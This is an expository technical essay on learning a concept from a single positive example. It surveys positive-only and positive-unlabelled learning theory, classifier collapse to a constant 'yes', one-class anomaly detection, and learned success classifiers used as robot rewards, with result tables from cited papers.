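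Ben-David and colleagues show that learning from positive examples alone doesn't require the class to contain the safe answer, meaning the smallest set that fits the sample. In their counterexample, the objects are the whole numbers from 1 up, and the possible concepts are {1}, {2}, and every set {1, 2, i} where i is at least 3. Suppose the learner sees many 1s, many 2s and nothing else. The concept must be some {1, 2, i}, but the sample doesn't show which, and the safe answer, {1, 2}, isn't in the class. The learner can instead choose i at random from, say, 1,000 numbers. The true third member is probably rare, since it didn't appear in the sample, so missing it adds little error. Any particular non-member has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being chosen, so the expected error from false positives is at most 0.1%.

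They prove that proper learning is possible exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and satisfies a condition they call *uniform exterior separability*. The condition requires that, for any small share η, there is a fixed number M that works for every sample the class allows. For each such sample, there must be a list of M rules that fit it, with every object that isn't certain to be a member appearing in at most a share η of those rules.

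Hedging can fail even in a class of only two rules. Suppose the objects are 0, 1 and 2, and the possible rules are {0, 1} and {0, 2}. A learner may see only 0s. It must then accept either 1 or 2, and the one it accepts could be a common object that the true rule excludes.

The same difficulty appears in the toy world if we try to rule out useless answers like "only this object" by dropping the conjunctions that require all four attributes. If the sample contains only the original dax, any remaining rule that fits also accepts at least one of its four nearest neighbours. Choosing among these rules at random doesn't help enough, because at least a quarter of the rules in any list must accept the same neighbour. The class therefore fails the condition, and no number of positive examples guarantees a low error for a proper learner.

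Ben-David and colleagues also consider samples made up of copies of one object. A learner that makes no random choices cannot hedge in this case, and they prove that it can succeed only if, for every object, the intersection of all the rules that accept it is itself in the class. Otherwise, some distribution over at most two objects gives the learner an error of at least 50%, however many copies it sees.

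In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) construct a class of VC dimension two for which the existence of such a learner can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics, assuming those axioms are consistent. The domain of this class is a very large infinite set. On countable domains, such a learner exists whenever a class meets the two conditions for proper learning and the condition on single objects.

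### Using unlabelled objects in place of non-members

A learner without examples of non-members may still have plenty of *unlabelled data*, which are objects from the domain without labels. Medical records, for example, show who has a confirmed disease but rarely show that anyone else doesn't have it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, define *positive-unlabelled learning*, or PU learning, as learning a yes-or-no classifier from positive and unlabelled data alone.

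Unlabelled data would let the learner solve the problem with the 1,000 points on a circle. The non-member makes up about half of the unlabelled sample but never appears among the positive examples, so the learner can identify it.

The same comparison gives an estimate of any rule's error. Let π be the share of members in the domain, U the share of unlabelled objects that the rule accepts, and F the share of members that it rejects. The rule wrongly rejects a share πF of all objects. It correctly accepts a share π(1 − F), so the rest of what it accepts, U − π(1 − F), must be non-members. Adding the two kinds of error gives

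error = πF + U − π(1 − F) = U − π + 2πF.

The learner can estimate U from the unlabelled data and F from the positive examples, but it needs another source for π. The table shows the formula's results for the toy world, first with the true share of daxes, 25%, and then with a learner's wrong assumption of 5%.

| Rule for "dax" | Unlabelled objects accepted (U) | Daxes rejected (F) | Estimated error with π = 25% | Estimated error with π = 5% |
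|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the example itself | 6.25% | 75% | 18.75% | 8.75% |
| Round, red and smooth | 12.5% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Round and red (correct) | 25% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Round | 50% | 0% | 25% | 45% |
| Everything | 100% | 0% | 75% | 95% |

With the right share, the estimates equal the true errors. With a share of 5%, "only the example itself" looks best, because the learner counts most of the unlabelled daxes as non-members. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, note that most work on PU learning assumes that π is known, that the positive examples are a fair sample of the members, or both. They prove bounds on the sample sizes needed without assuming that the learner knows π.

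The unlabelled data may also come from the wrong source. For example, a hospital might have unlabelled scans only from another hospital. Lee and colleagues call this source a *reference distribution*. They assume, roughly, that any kind of object rare in the reference distribution is also rare in the domain. This holds if half of the reference sample comes from the domain and the rest is arbitrary junk. Under this assumption, they prove that every class of finite VC dimension, including half-planes, is learnable. *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (2026) explains that the reference sample helps the learner find the regions where objects are common.

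A natural method is to treat every unlabelled object as a non-member and choose the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. This works when the unlabelled data come from the right source, because members make up a larger share of the positive sample than of the unlabelled one. Lee and colleagues show that the method can fail when the unlabelled data come from a different distribution. Suppose 70% of the unlabelled sample consists of round, red, rough, large daxes, and the other 15 kinds of object make up 2% each. If both samples count equally, the correct rule, "round and red", has an average error of 38%, because it accepts every positive example but also 76% of the unlabelled sample. "Round, red and smooth" rejects half of the positive examples but accepts only 4% of the unlabelled sample, so its average error is 27% and the learner wrongly prefers it.

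Lee and colleagues start instead from a practical method, which looks for the rule accepting the fewest unlabelled objects while still accepting nearly all the positive examples. Here it finds "round and red". One run isn't reliable in general, so they repeat the method about 1/ε times, concentrating on regions where the previous run may have done badly, and return the intersection of the resulting rules. The final rule may lie outside the original class, and they show that no proper learner could give the same guarantee.

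They need many examples. Their general bound for half-planes is about 2,400 examples from each source, before constant and logarithmic factors, when half the reference sample is junk and the learner is allowed an error of 10% and a 5% chance of failure.

### What this means for a single dax

All the positive guarantees above concern large samples, and none gives a useful bound for one example. Unlimited unlabelled data doesn't change this. With one dax, the learner's estimate of F is 0% for every rule that accepts it, so the estimated error is U − π. The rule with the lowest estimated error is the one that accepts the fewest unlabelled objects, which is "only this object". Lee and colleagues' method would give the same rule. A learner could do better if it assumed, for instance, that categories have gaps between them. Stephen Muggleton has proved a bound for a single positive example, but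 it depends on assumptions about how the example was chosen.

A learner that can ask questions is much better off. According to *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026), Valiant's original learner saw only positive examples but could also ask whether an object of its choice was a member of the concept. If "dax" is a conjunction, one dax and four questions are enough to learn it. The learner asks about each of the four objects that differ from the dax in one attribute, and that attribute matters only if the answer is no. For "round and red", the answer is no for the square object and the blue object, and yes for the rough object and the large object.

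## What a standard classifier learns from one label

Most classifiers can't request more information, and training only lowers their loss on the labels they have. If the only labeled example is a dax, one very common classifier will label either all 16 objects or 11 of them as daxes, depending on how the attributes are encoded as numbers.

### Logistic regression on a single dax

*Logistic regression* represents an object as a list of numbers x. It multiplies each number by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant b, called the *bias term* (unrelated to inductive bias). This gives a score, s = w·x + b, which is converted to a probability of membership, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The classifier accepts an object if p is above 50%, that is, if s is positive.

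*Gradient descent* repeatedly changes the weights and bias by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For an object labelled as a member, the loss is −ln p.

1. The weights and the bias term start at zero, so the dax has a score of zero and p is 50%.
2. Each step adds η(1 − p)x to the weights and η(1 − p) to the bias term, where η is a small number that sets the step size.
3. Every step therefore adds a multiple of the same x. After any number of steps, w = ax and b = a, for some positive number a.
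4. The score of another object x' is then a(x·x' + 1).

The number a keeps growing because p never quite reaches 100%, but this growth doesn't change the sign of any score. The classifier accepts x' whenever x·x' is greater than −1.

We can write the dax as (1, 1, 1, 1). If the other value of each attribute is 0, then x·x' is the number of attributes that the two objects share. It can't be negative, so the classifier accepts everything. If the other value is −1, each difference subtracts one, so an object that differs in k attributes has x·x' = 4 − 2k. The classifier accepts it only if k is at most two. The table shows the probabilities when the dax's own probability reaches 99%.

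| Attributes in which the object differs from the dax | Number of objects | Probability, values 0 and 1 | Probability, values −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 4 | 98% | 94% |
| 2 | 6 | 94% | 71% |
| 3 | 4 | 86% | 29% |
| 4 | 1 | 71% | 6% |

Both classifiers encode the dax as (1, 1, 1, 1), so they have the same weights, bias and loss at every step. They differ only in the numbers that stand for "square", "blue", "rough" and "large", which never appeared in training. If "dax" means "round and red", both accept all the daxes, but one also accepts 12 non-daxes and the other accepts seven.

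The result depends on how the features are coded. If the dax is (0, 0, 0, 0), the weights never change and every object gets the same score. If 1 stands for round and red but 0 stands for smooth and small, the dax is (1, 1, 0, 0). The classifier still accepts everything, but it gives the four round, red objects the highest scores. This ranking is perfect only because of an arbitrary choice of coding.

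The loss depends only on the dax's score, so it gives no reason to prefer one of these rules over another. A classifier with all its weights at zero and a large bias term accepts everything in every coding, yet its loss is as low as that of any other classifier that gives the dax the same score. Gradient descent from zero doesn't reach that solution here because it has its own inductive bias. Among all the weights and bias terms that give the dax a particular score, it finds the ones with the smallest sum of squares.

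Many implementations make this worse by penalizing large weights, a standard precaution against overfitting, but not the bias term. The classifier then minimizes the penalty by keeping the weights at zero and raising the bias term until it accepts the dax, so it accepts all 16 objects even when the features take the values −1 and 1. Rewarding a learner for answering yes to the dax can push its weights in the same direction as the label does.

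### Deep networks and the constant yes

A deep network passes its input through several layers of weights before it computes a score. It can also reach a loss near zero without using the input, if its last layer has zero weights and a large positive bias. The network then answers "yes" to every input. Other functions can fit the single label equally well, so whether training produces this one depends on the network.

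*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) examines which rules a network computes when its weights are random and its inputs are zeros and ones. For a single layer with n inputs and no bias term, the paper proves that the number of objects the network accepts is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2^n − 1. In the toy world, each number from 0 to 15 therefore has a one in 16 chance. A network that accepts 15 objects accepts everything except the object written as all zeros, which always scores zero and is never accepted. Among the random networks that accept the dax, written as (1, 1, 1, 1), one in eight therefore accepts every object except the dax's exact opposite, (0, 0, 0, 0). If all concepts that fit the dax were equally likely, the chance would be one in 32,768.

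The coding matters here too. With the values −1 and 1, the same one-layer network gives opposite objects opposite scores, so it always accepts exactly half of them. Mingard and colleagues found that the difference between the codings soon disappears as layers are added. With very many layers, "nothing" and "everything" each have a probability close to 50%. One positive label rules out "nothing", so "everything" is almost the only candidate left. This result applies to untrained networks, although the paper gives some evidence that training favours the same rules.

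In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained networks to reproduce their input, using one picture of a handwritten 7 as the only example. At least two simple rules fit this example: copy the input, or always draw this 7. All the networks reproduced the 7, but their outputs for new pictures differed greatly from one network to another.

- Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture, learned to copy fairly accurately if they had up to about five layers.
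- Convolutional networks with 20 layers drew the 7 in response to everything.
- Those of intermediate depth did neither, and produced something like the outlines of the new picture.
- Shallow fully connected networks, in which every pixel feeds into every unit, produced mostly noise for pictures unlike the 7. Deeper ones tended towards a constant picture.

Larger filters and smaller training pictures also made the constant answer more likely, and the random starting weights had a big effect. The 20-layer network could learn to copy when it had 60,000 examples, so one example had left both copying and the constant answer possible, and the network's depth had determined which it learned. Although the task isn't classification, its simplest case has the same mathematics as the dax. Zhang and colleagues prove that training a one-layer network changes its response only to the part of a new picture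 that lies along the example. The random starting weights still determine its response to the rest.

Networks trained on many examples can also revert to a constant prediction. According to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), as inputs get further from the training data, a network's predictions often approach the constant that best fits the training labels. When every label is "yes", that constant is "yes". If the pattern holds for a network trained only on daxes, it would wrongly accept even the objects least like a dax.

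People rarely train a deep network from scratch on one label. They take a network *pretrained* on a large collection of images and use the numbers it computes for an image, its *features*, in place of attributes like shape and colour. These features can be far more informative than raw pixels, but what logistic regression learns from them still depends on how they are coded. Some common image networks produce features that are never negative, so x·x' can't be negative either, and a logistic regression trained from zero on one picture accepts every picture. Subtracting the average features of some large collection avoids this, but the rule then depends partly on which collection is used.

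### One-class methods and collapse

*One-class classification* methods are designed for training data that contain only members. Engineers often use them for *anomaly detection*, where the members are normal items and anything else is a fault. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, describe the two classic methods:

- A *one-class support vector machine* (one-class SVM) looks for a flat boundary that separates most of the examples from the origin, the point where every feature is zero, by as wide a margin as possible.
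- *Support vector data description* (SVDD) looks for the smallest sphere that contains most of the examples.

Both methods avoid answering "yes" to everything by making the accepted region small or pushing its boundary towards the examples. With a single dax as the example, they reject every other object. The smallest sphere around one point has a radius of zero, so SVDD accepts only the example. In its simplest form, a one-class SVM trained on one example x has weights that point along x, as in logistic regression, but its boundary passes through the example. It accepts x' only if x·x' is at least x·x. For a dax written as (1, 1, 1, 1), that threshold is 4, which no other object reaches in either coding.

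Logistic regression and the one-class SVM therefore rank the 16 objects in the same order. Logistic regression accepts every object that scores above −1, while the one-class SVM accepts only those that score 4 or more, and the dax gives no reason to prefer either cut-off. Both methods also depend on how the features are coded. If the dax is coded as (1, 1, 0, 0) and the other objects are recoded to match, the one-class SVM accepts exactly the four round, red objects.

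One example gives no estimate of *spread* (how much members differ from each other). If one dax weighs 10 grams, the next could weigh 10.1 grams or 50. The usual formula for estimating variance divides by the number of examples minus one, which here is zero. Both classic methods have a setting that limits the share of examples left outside the boundary, but with one example that share can only be 0% or 100%.

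The example may not be near the middle of its category either. *One-Shot Image Classification by Learning to Restore Prototypes* (Xue, 2020) points out that a single training image far from the centre of its class shifts the decision boundary. Even a typical example is a poor substitute for the centre when there are many features. If the features vary independently and by the same amount, members are typically about 1.4 times as far from a randomly chosen member as from the centre. A sphere around the example must therefore be about 1.4 times as wide as a sphere around the centre to include them. With 100 features, its volume is about 10^15 times larger, which leaves far more room for non-members.

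To draw a tight boundary around the examples, Ruff and colleagues' *Deep SVDD* trains a network to place them as close as possible to a centre c. The distance of a new object's output from c is its anomaly score. This is meant to make the network learn what the examples have in common. But the network can also place *every* input at c, which makes all the distances zero and gives a perfect loss. Ruff and colleagues call this *hypersphere collapse*, and it is equivalent to a constant "yes".

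They prove that three design choices permit collapse, and recommend a way to avoid each.

| Design choice | How the network can collapse | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training adjusts the centre c | All weights become zero, and c moves to the resulting output | Fix c before training, away from that output |
| Layers have bias terms | A layer ignores its input, and its bias term produces c | Remove the bias terms |
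| Units have an upper or lower limit other than zero | Large weights hold a unit at its limit, so it acts as a bias term | Use units without such limits |

These remedies exclude particular constant solutions, but nothing in the loss pushes non-members away from c. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls preventing collapse a recurring question, and *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse among the method's weaknesses.

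Deep SVDD has hardly anything to learn from one example, even if it doesn't collapse. Ruff and colleagues recommend setting c to the average of the untrained network's outputs for the training examples. With only one example, that average is the example's own output, so its distance from c is zero before training starts.

Their experiments used many more examples, about 6,000 pictures of each handwritten digit and 5,000 of each kind of object in a set of small photographs. They measured success by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen non-member gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen member, so 50% is chance. The simpler version of Deep SVDD scored between 88.5% and 99.7% on the digits. On the photographs it ranged from 50.8% for birds to 75.9% for ships. Even after training on thousands of bird pictures, without any non-members, it separated birds from other things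 barely better than chance.

### Borrowed negatives

The obvious remedy is to collect non-members, such as random pictures from the web or pictures from other labelled categories, and label them all "no". Kruspe notes that few-shot methods commonly turn recognition of one concept into a two-class problem in this way, but objects that modelling a class nobody is interested in takes effort. She instead adds a "null" class that needs no training of its own.

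Borrowed negatives keep the classifier from always answering "yes", but the choice of negatives can then determine the concept it learns. Suppose the background consists of the eight square objects. If logistic regression trains for long enough, it finds the boundary with the widest gap between the dax and the background. That boundary depends only on shape, so the classifier accepts all eight round objects, in either coding. If the background consists of the eight blue objects, the same method learns "red" from the same dax. If it consists of all 15 other objects, the classifier eventually accepts only the example, because the three other daxes are in the background and so are labeled as non-members.

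The same happens with photographs. Suppose the only picture of a lynx shows it in snow at night, and the background pictures are mostly of streets and kitchens in daylight. A rule that detects snow would separate the two perfectly. Negatives from the same wildlife camera would be better because they would include snow without a lynx. But some of them may show a lynx, a problem that positive-unlabelled learning tries to handle. The number of negatives also matters. With 1,000 of them, a classifier that always says no gets almost every training picture right.

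Another option is to generate negatives. *Semantic Iterative Reconstruction* (2026) describes methods that create realistic artificial lesions from one or a few normal medical images and train on them. *LLM meets Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot One-Class Classification* (2024) mentions a method that generates negatives to avoid representation collapse. Generating negatives requires an assumption about how non-members differ from members. Training on artificial lesions may help a classifier find real lesions that resemble them, but it doesn't teach the classifier to detect other kinds of abnormality.

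### Predicting a classifier from one image

Kozerawski and Turk's system, CLEAR, uses other categories to learn how a picture tends to relate to the boundary of its category, instead of treating pictures from those categories as negatives for the new one. It does this in three steps.

1. A pretrained network turns pictures into features. For many categories in ImageNet, a large labelled collection of photographs, the researchers compute a decision boundary.
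2. A second network trains on pairs, each consisting of one picture and the boundary of its category. It learns to predict the boundary from the picture.
3. For a new category, the second network receives one picture and predicts a boundary. The system uses this boundary to classify all other pictures.

The system needs no negative examples for the new category, but it has already learned from a great many labelled pictures of other things in ImageNet. The inductive bias it gained from them should help to the extent that new categories resemble those in ImageNet.

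Kozerawski and Turk tested the system on five collections and published these results for three of them on a poster. *F1* combines the share of accepted pictures that are members with the share of members that are accepted, and is high only if both shares are high. *Mean average precision* (MAP) measures how well a method ranks members above non-members, without requiring a cut-off. The maximum for both measures is 1.

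| Collection | Chance, F1 / MAP | One-class SVM, F1 / MAP | CLEAR, F1 / MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| General objects (Caltech-256) | 0.008 / 0.005 | 0.011 / 0.061 | 0.176 / 0.364 |
| Flowers (102 kinds) | 0.019 / 0.013 | 0.016 / 0.068 | 0.087 / 0.193 |
| Indoor scenes (67 kinds) | 0.029 / 0.019 | 0.003 / 0.025 | 0.111 / 0.209 |

If the categories in each collection were equally large, a rule that accepts every picture would have F1 scores of about 0.008, 0.019 and 0.029, the same as the chance figures. So the one-class SVM did worse than accepting everything on two of the three collections. It ranked pictures better than chance on all three, which suggests that much of its low F1 came from a poorly placed cut-off.

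CLEAR improved greatly on both, but an F1 of 0.176 is still low. If precision and recall were equal, the system would find fewer than one in five members of a category, and more than four in five of the pictures it accepted would be wrong. Kozerawski and Turk call the results "weak classifiers". They say the problem of class granularity, or how to understand the breadth of a category from a single example, remains unsolved. A boundary learned from ImageNet categories can reflect how broad such categories usually are, but the same picture of a Dalmatian might stand for "Dalmatian" or "dog", and the system predicts only one boundary for it.

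### One normal image and pretrained features

Recent anomaly detectors do much better from one image, but on a narrower task. *One Subspace Is Not Enough* (Pröll and Hegenbart, 2026) describes a method that starts with one picture of a faultless product and needs no further training. A pretrained network, DINOv2, divides the picture into small patches and computes features for each. The method sorts the patches into up to 128 groups with similar features and finds the main directions in which the features vary within each group. A patch in a new picture is suspicious if no group's usual variation can account for it. The picture's overall score is the average suspicion score across the most suspicious 1% of its area.

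| Normal images used | MVTec AD | VisA | Real-IAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.33% | 94.00% | 90.88% |
| 4 | 98.58% | 96.21% | 93.03% |

The figures are AUROC for whole images on three datasets of industrial products. For comparison, *SubspaceAD* (2026), a closely related method, reaches 99.2% on MVTec AD and 98.2% on VisA with all the normal training images, so one image is enough to achieve most of that performance.

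The method gets many points from its one image, so it is consistent with the argument that one point gives no estimate of spread. Pröll and Hegenbart limit the number of groups so that each has at least 20 patches on average, so 128 groups need at least 2,560 patches. Many of these come from 30 rotated copies of the image. Using the copies means assuming that rotating a product doesn't make it faulty, which the image can't confirm. The researchers had to leave the rotations out for transistors, where the wrong orientation can be the fault. Results often varied as much with the choice of normal image as with the choice of method.

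A high AUROC also doesn't provide a yes-or-no rule. It measures only whether faulty products score higher than normal ones, but a factory also needs to know the score at which to remove a product from the line. *Anomaly as Non-Conformity via Training-Free Graph Laplacian Energy Minimization* (2026), another method that works from one normal image, reports a perfect maximum F1 for detecting which pictures of a grid material show faults. "Maximum" means the F1 at the best possible cut-off, which the evaluators can find because they have the test labels. Someone with only one normal image would have to set the cut-off another way.

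In industrial inspection, the breadth of the category is also much clearer, because "normal" refers to good specimens of the product being inspected, not to all products or everything made of metal. *LLM meets Vision-Language Models* removes some of the same ambiguity for ordinary categories by giving the system the category's name and no examples. The names "Dalmatian" and "dog" distinguish two categories that the same photograph could illustrate.

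## What a reward signal adds and what it leaves open

A learner that always answers "yes" can also get a perfect score when it receives rewards instead of labels. In *reinforcement learning*, a learner tries actions, receives a reward for each outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that were rewarded well. With one positive example, a trainer can either reward the learner for accepting the dax, or show it one successful outcome and leave it to work out which other outcomes deserve a reward.

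### Rewarding a classifier for accepting the dax

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the learner always sees the same dax and can accept it, for a reward of 1, or reject it, for a reward of 0. Suppose the policy is the logistic regression described earlier, which takes the dax as a list of numbers x and accepts it with probability p.

*Policy gradient* methods adjust the weights to make rewarded actions more likely. The simplest one multiplies the gradient of the chosen action's log probability by the reward.

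1. If the learner accepts, the reward is 1, so the update follows the gradient of ln p. A supervised learner makes the same update when someone labels the dax as a member, adding η(1 − p)x to the weights.
2. If the learner rejects, the reward is 0, so the product is zero and nothing changes.
3. The learner accepts with probability p, so its average update to the weights is ηp(1 − p)x, which is p times the supervised one.

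Every update is still a multiple of x, so a learner that starts from zero still ends up accepting either all 16 objects or 11 of them, depending on the coding. The reward changes only the speed of learning. With a reward instead of a label, a learner that starts with a 1% chance of accepting needs about 19 times as many small steps, on average, to reach 50%. A learner that never accepts gets no reward, so it never learns.

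In practice, most methods subtract a *baseline*, such as the average of recent rewards, from each reward. With a baseline of 0.5, rejecting the dax counts as −0.5 instead of 0, so the learner now learns from rejections too. Accepting it counts as 0.5 instead of 1, which offsets this change, so the average update is still ηp(1 − p)x. The learner also gets no new information about the other 15 objects. Because there are only two possible answers, it can infer that this object is a dax from either a reward of 0 for "no" or a reward of 1 for "yes".

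A policy that always accepts gets the full reward every time. Its factor 1 − p is zero, so training stops changing it. A policy that accepts only this dax gets the same rewards, so further rounds with the same dax can't distinguish the two.

Practising on other objects for reward doesn't necessarily help. Suppose "dax" means "round and red", and the learner judges 16 objects, four of which are daxes. If it earns one point for each dax it accepts and nothing otherwise, accepting everything scores 4, which is the maximum. If it also loses a point for each wrong acceptance, accepting everything scores −8, while using the rule "round and red" still scores 4. The penalty works because it identifies objects that aren't daxes, so the learner no longer has only positive examples.

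### Using a success classifier as the reward

Suppose a robot must put a dax in a tray, and its owner has one photograph of the finished job. Writing a program that recognises success in every possible camera image is hard, so the owner could instead train a classifier on examples of success and use its output as the reward. The concept is then "success", and the domain is the set of *states*, all the situations the robot can get into.

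*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes a common version, in which the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability of success. This reward often rises smoothly as the robot nears the goal, so it can guide the robot before it succeeds.

Training moves the policy towards whatever the classifier scores highly, including states it scores highly by mistake. Suppose the robot can reach 1,000 states, only one of which is a success, and the classifier accepts that one but also 1% of the others. It classifies 99% of the states correctly, but it accepts about 11 of them, so a policy that ends up in one of these at random succeeds only about 9% of the time. If the false successes are easier to reach than the real one, the policy will succeed even less often.

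A classifier's accuracy on a fixed set of test pictures can be misleading because the policy changes which states the classifier has to score. Singh and colleagues note that the policy can reach states unlike any in the classifier's training data. They attribute the policy's exploitation of the classifier to false positives, since a policy trained to get high scores isn't rewarded for reaching a success that the classifier rejects. A narrower rule for success leaves fewer false positives, but it may also leave the robot with no reward to learn from.

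### Treating the robot's own attempts as failures

A robot produces plenty of unlabelled data while it practises, and most of its early attempts fail. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, a method that needs only samples of desired outcomes instead of full demonstrations. As Singh and colleagues describe it, VICE keeps retraining its classifier with states from the policy's own experience as negative examples. If the policy finds a state that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, that state soon appears among the negatives and its score falls.

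This removes many false positives, but the labels become less accurate as the robot improves. Suppose 90 of its latest 100 pictures, all labelled negative, show a dax in the tray. A classifier that correctly recognises success will contradict 90 of those labels. One that detects the lighting in the owner's photograph may match all 100, and it then gives a low reward to almost everything the robot does, including putting the dax in the tray.

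*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) identifies this problem in generative adversarial imitation learning, a related method that trains a classifier to tell an expert's behaviour from the robot's. The paper proposes using positive-unlabelled learning instead, treating the robot's attempts as unlabelled because they include successes as well as failures. The method estimates the loss on failures by subtracting the successes' share from the loss on all attempts. A deep network can fit the data so closely that this estimate becomes negative, which is impossible for a real loss, so the paper uses a version that limits how far the estimate can fall.

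Xu and Denil also apply the method to rewards learned from human ratings. The ratings usually cover only a small part of what the robot might do, and the learned reward can be far too high elsewhere. They train a second classifier, with the rated states as positives and the robot's experience as unlabelled data, to identify states where the reward is probably reliable. The robot gets no reward in other states. They report large improvements for both uses, on a standard benchmark and two robot manipulation tasks.

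The method still needs a value for the share of successes among the attempts. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), which uses a fixed collection of past attempts, sets this share to 50% throughout. A robot that keeps practising may go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding, so no fixed value would be right for the whole of training. With only one photograph, a sufficiently flexible classifier can also get the lowest estimated loss by accepting only that photograph, as in the earlier example with unlimited unlabelled data.

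In Singh and colleagues' own solution, the robot regularly shows the user the state it has reached since the last question that has the highest predicted chance of success, and asks whether it is a success. They also tried asking about the states where the classifier was least certain, but this worked less well. The robot needs accurate answers only about states it might wrongly pursue. With 25 to 75 questions per run and one to four hours of practice, a real robot learned to push mugs onto a coaster, put books on a shelf and drape cloth over an object.

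### Learning what counts as success from a few examples

Experience with other tasks can reduce the number of examples needed for a new one. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on successes and failures from many tasks so that it could learn a new task's goal from five pictures of success. For arranging objects, the training data covered 122 tasks, with roughly 25 successes and 45 failures each. From such data, the classifier could learn, for example, that a fork's position relative to a plate matters but the robot arm's position doesn't.

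In a simulated building, the resulting rewards led an agent to the right object in 77.8% of trials. Rewards based on the distance between pictures did so in 33.0% of trials when the distance compared pixels and 44.0% when it compared features from a neural network. Xie and colleagues gave no reward when the classifier's confidence was below a threshold, to reduce the effect of false positives. When they used reinforcement learning to shape a simulated rope, most of the poor results still came from policies that scored well by exploiting the classifier's errors. The extra tasks and the threshold had not removed the problem, even with five examples instead of one.

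*Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) does without a separate reward. Its method, *recursive classification of examples*, trains a classifier to predict whether a given action in a given state will lead to success. The examples of success are labelled positive. For the steps the robot takes, the classifier's own prediction for the next state forms part of the label. If the next state is likely to lead to success, the current one probably is too, so the predictions spread backwards from the examples.

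With 200 examples of success per task, simulated robots learned to pick up a hammer and knock in a nail, which none of the competing methods managed. The examples showed only the nail in the board, not how to get it there. In another test, the robot successfully reached objects whose size changed each time, even though this meant it couldn't recreate any of the example pictures exactly. The method struggled with harder tasks when it had to work from camera images, and its predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated.

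Eysenbach and colleagues also show that even many examples of success don't determine how likely each state is to be a success. Suppose a user gives the robot 50 successes obtained with method A and 50 with method B. If the user tried A 50 times and B 500 times, A always worked and B worked 10% of the time. But the 100 examples would look the same if the user had tried A 500 times and B 50 times. To choose between these possibilities, the robot needs an assumption about how often the user tried each method.

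The paper's main method assumes that the user visited states about as often as they occur in the robot's data, which can be wrong. If a person tidying a room mostly uses shelves at eye level while the robot spends more time near the bottom one, the robot would infer that higher shelves are better. The paper also proposes the more cautious goal of planning for the worst possible assumption, which favours policies that reach many of the examples instead of only the easiest ones.

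With a single success state, the problem becomes *goal-conditioned reinforcement learning*, in which the robot tries to reach exactly that state. The task is clear, but only the example itself counts as a success. If the photograph shows the dax in the left corner of the tray, the robot has no reason to count a dax in the right corner as a success too.

### Recent rewards from one demonstration or a general-purpose model

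A demonstration shows the steps that led to the final picture as well as the picture itself. *ReGIL* (Zhang, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) stores a single demonstration as a memory and uses it throughout training to guide the robot's exploration and construct rewards. With less than an hour of practice, real robots succeeded more than 75% of the time on three tasks, even though the robot's starting position and the target's position varied.

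*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 100% success on insertion tasks with one demonstration, better than an earlier system that started with 20. When the robot gets stuck, the method guides it to a recovery point and replays part of the demonstration. This is good evidence that one demonstration can make practice much more efficient, but weaker evidence about concept learning, because a robot can learn to insert one part reliably without learning which other parts should go in the same hole.

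*Dream2Reward* (2026) also learns from successful demonstrations alone. It predicts how the scene should change at each step of a successful attempt and bases the reward on how closely the robot's progress matches that prediction. The robot can therefore earn reward before it finishes the task. However, a valid way of doing the task that looks very different from the demonstrations may earn little reward.

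Another approach is to use a *vision-language model*, a network trained on a large set of images and text, to detect whether the robot has succeeded. The owner can then describe the task in words, which resolves some of the ambiguity in a photograph, but the model still classifies some failures as successes.

- In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a model judged whether a robot had completed a nut-assembly task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The paper's remedy is to use demonstrations to improve the model's instructions.
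- *RoboReward* (2026) found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged. The same model gave only two out of five to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.
- *VLAW* (2026) found that a smaller model was too optimistic when asked for a plain yes or no. Counting an attempt as successful only when the model's probability of "yes" exceeded 80% greatly reduced the false positives in a check of 40 attempts.

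*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines how the reward for the same attempt changes when someone rephrases the task. A written goal helps the learner choose between "this dax" and "any round object", but only if the model applies the description consistently.

### Why one demonstration fits many rewards

Working out a reward function from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the problem as inherently ill-posed, because different reward functions can make the same policy optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero for everything fits any demonstration, because no other behaviour would earn more than the demonstrator's.

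If the demonstrator puts a dax in the tray, the reward depends only on the final state, and movement carries no penalty, then the demonstration is optimal under every reward in this table. Each reward permits different behaviour when the robot later finds a round, red object and a round, blue one.

| State that earns a reward of 1 | What an optimal robot may do in the new scene |
|---|---|
| A round, red object is in the tray | Put the red object in the tray |
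| A round object is in the tray | Put either object in the tray |
| The gripper is above the tray | Move the empty gripper there |
| None (the reward is always zero) | Anything, including nothing |

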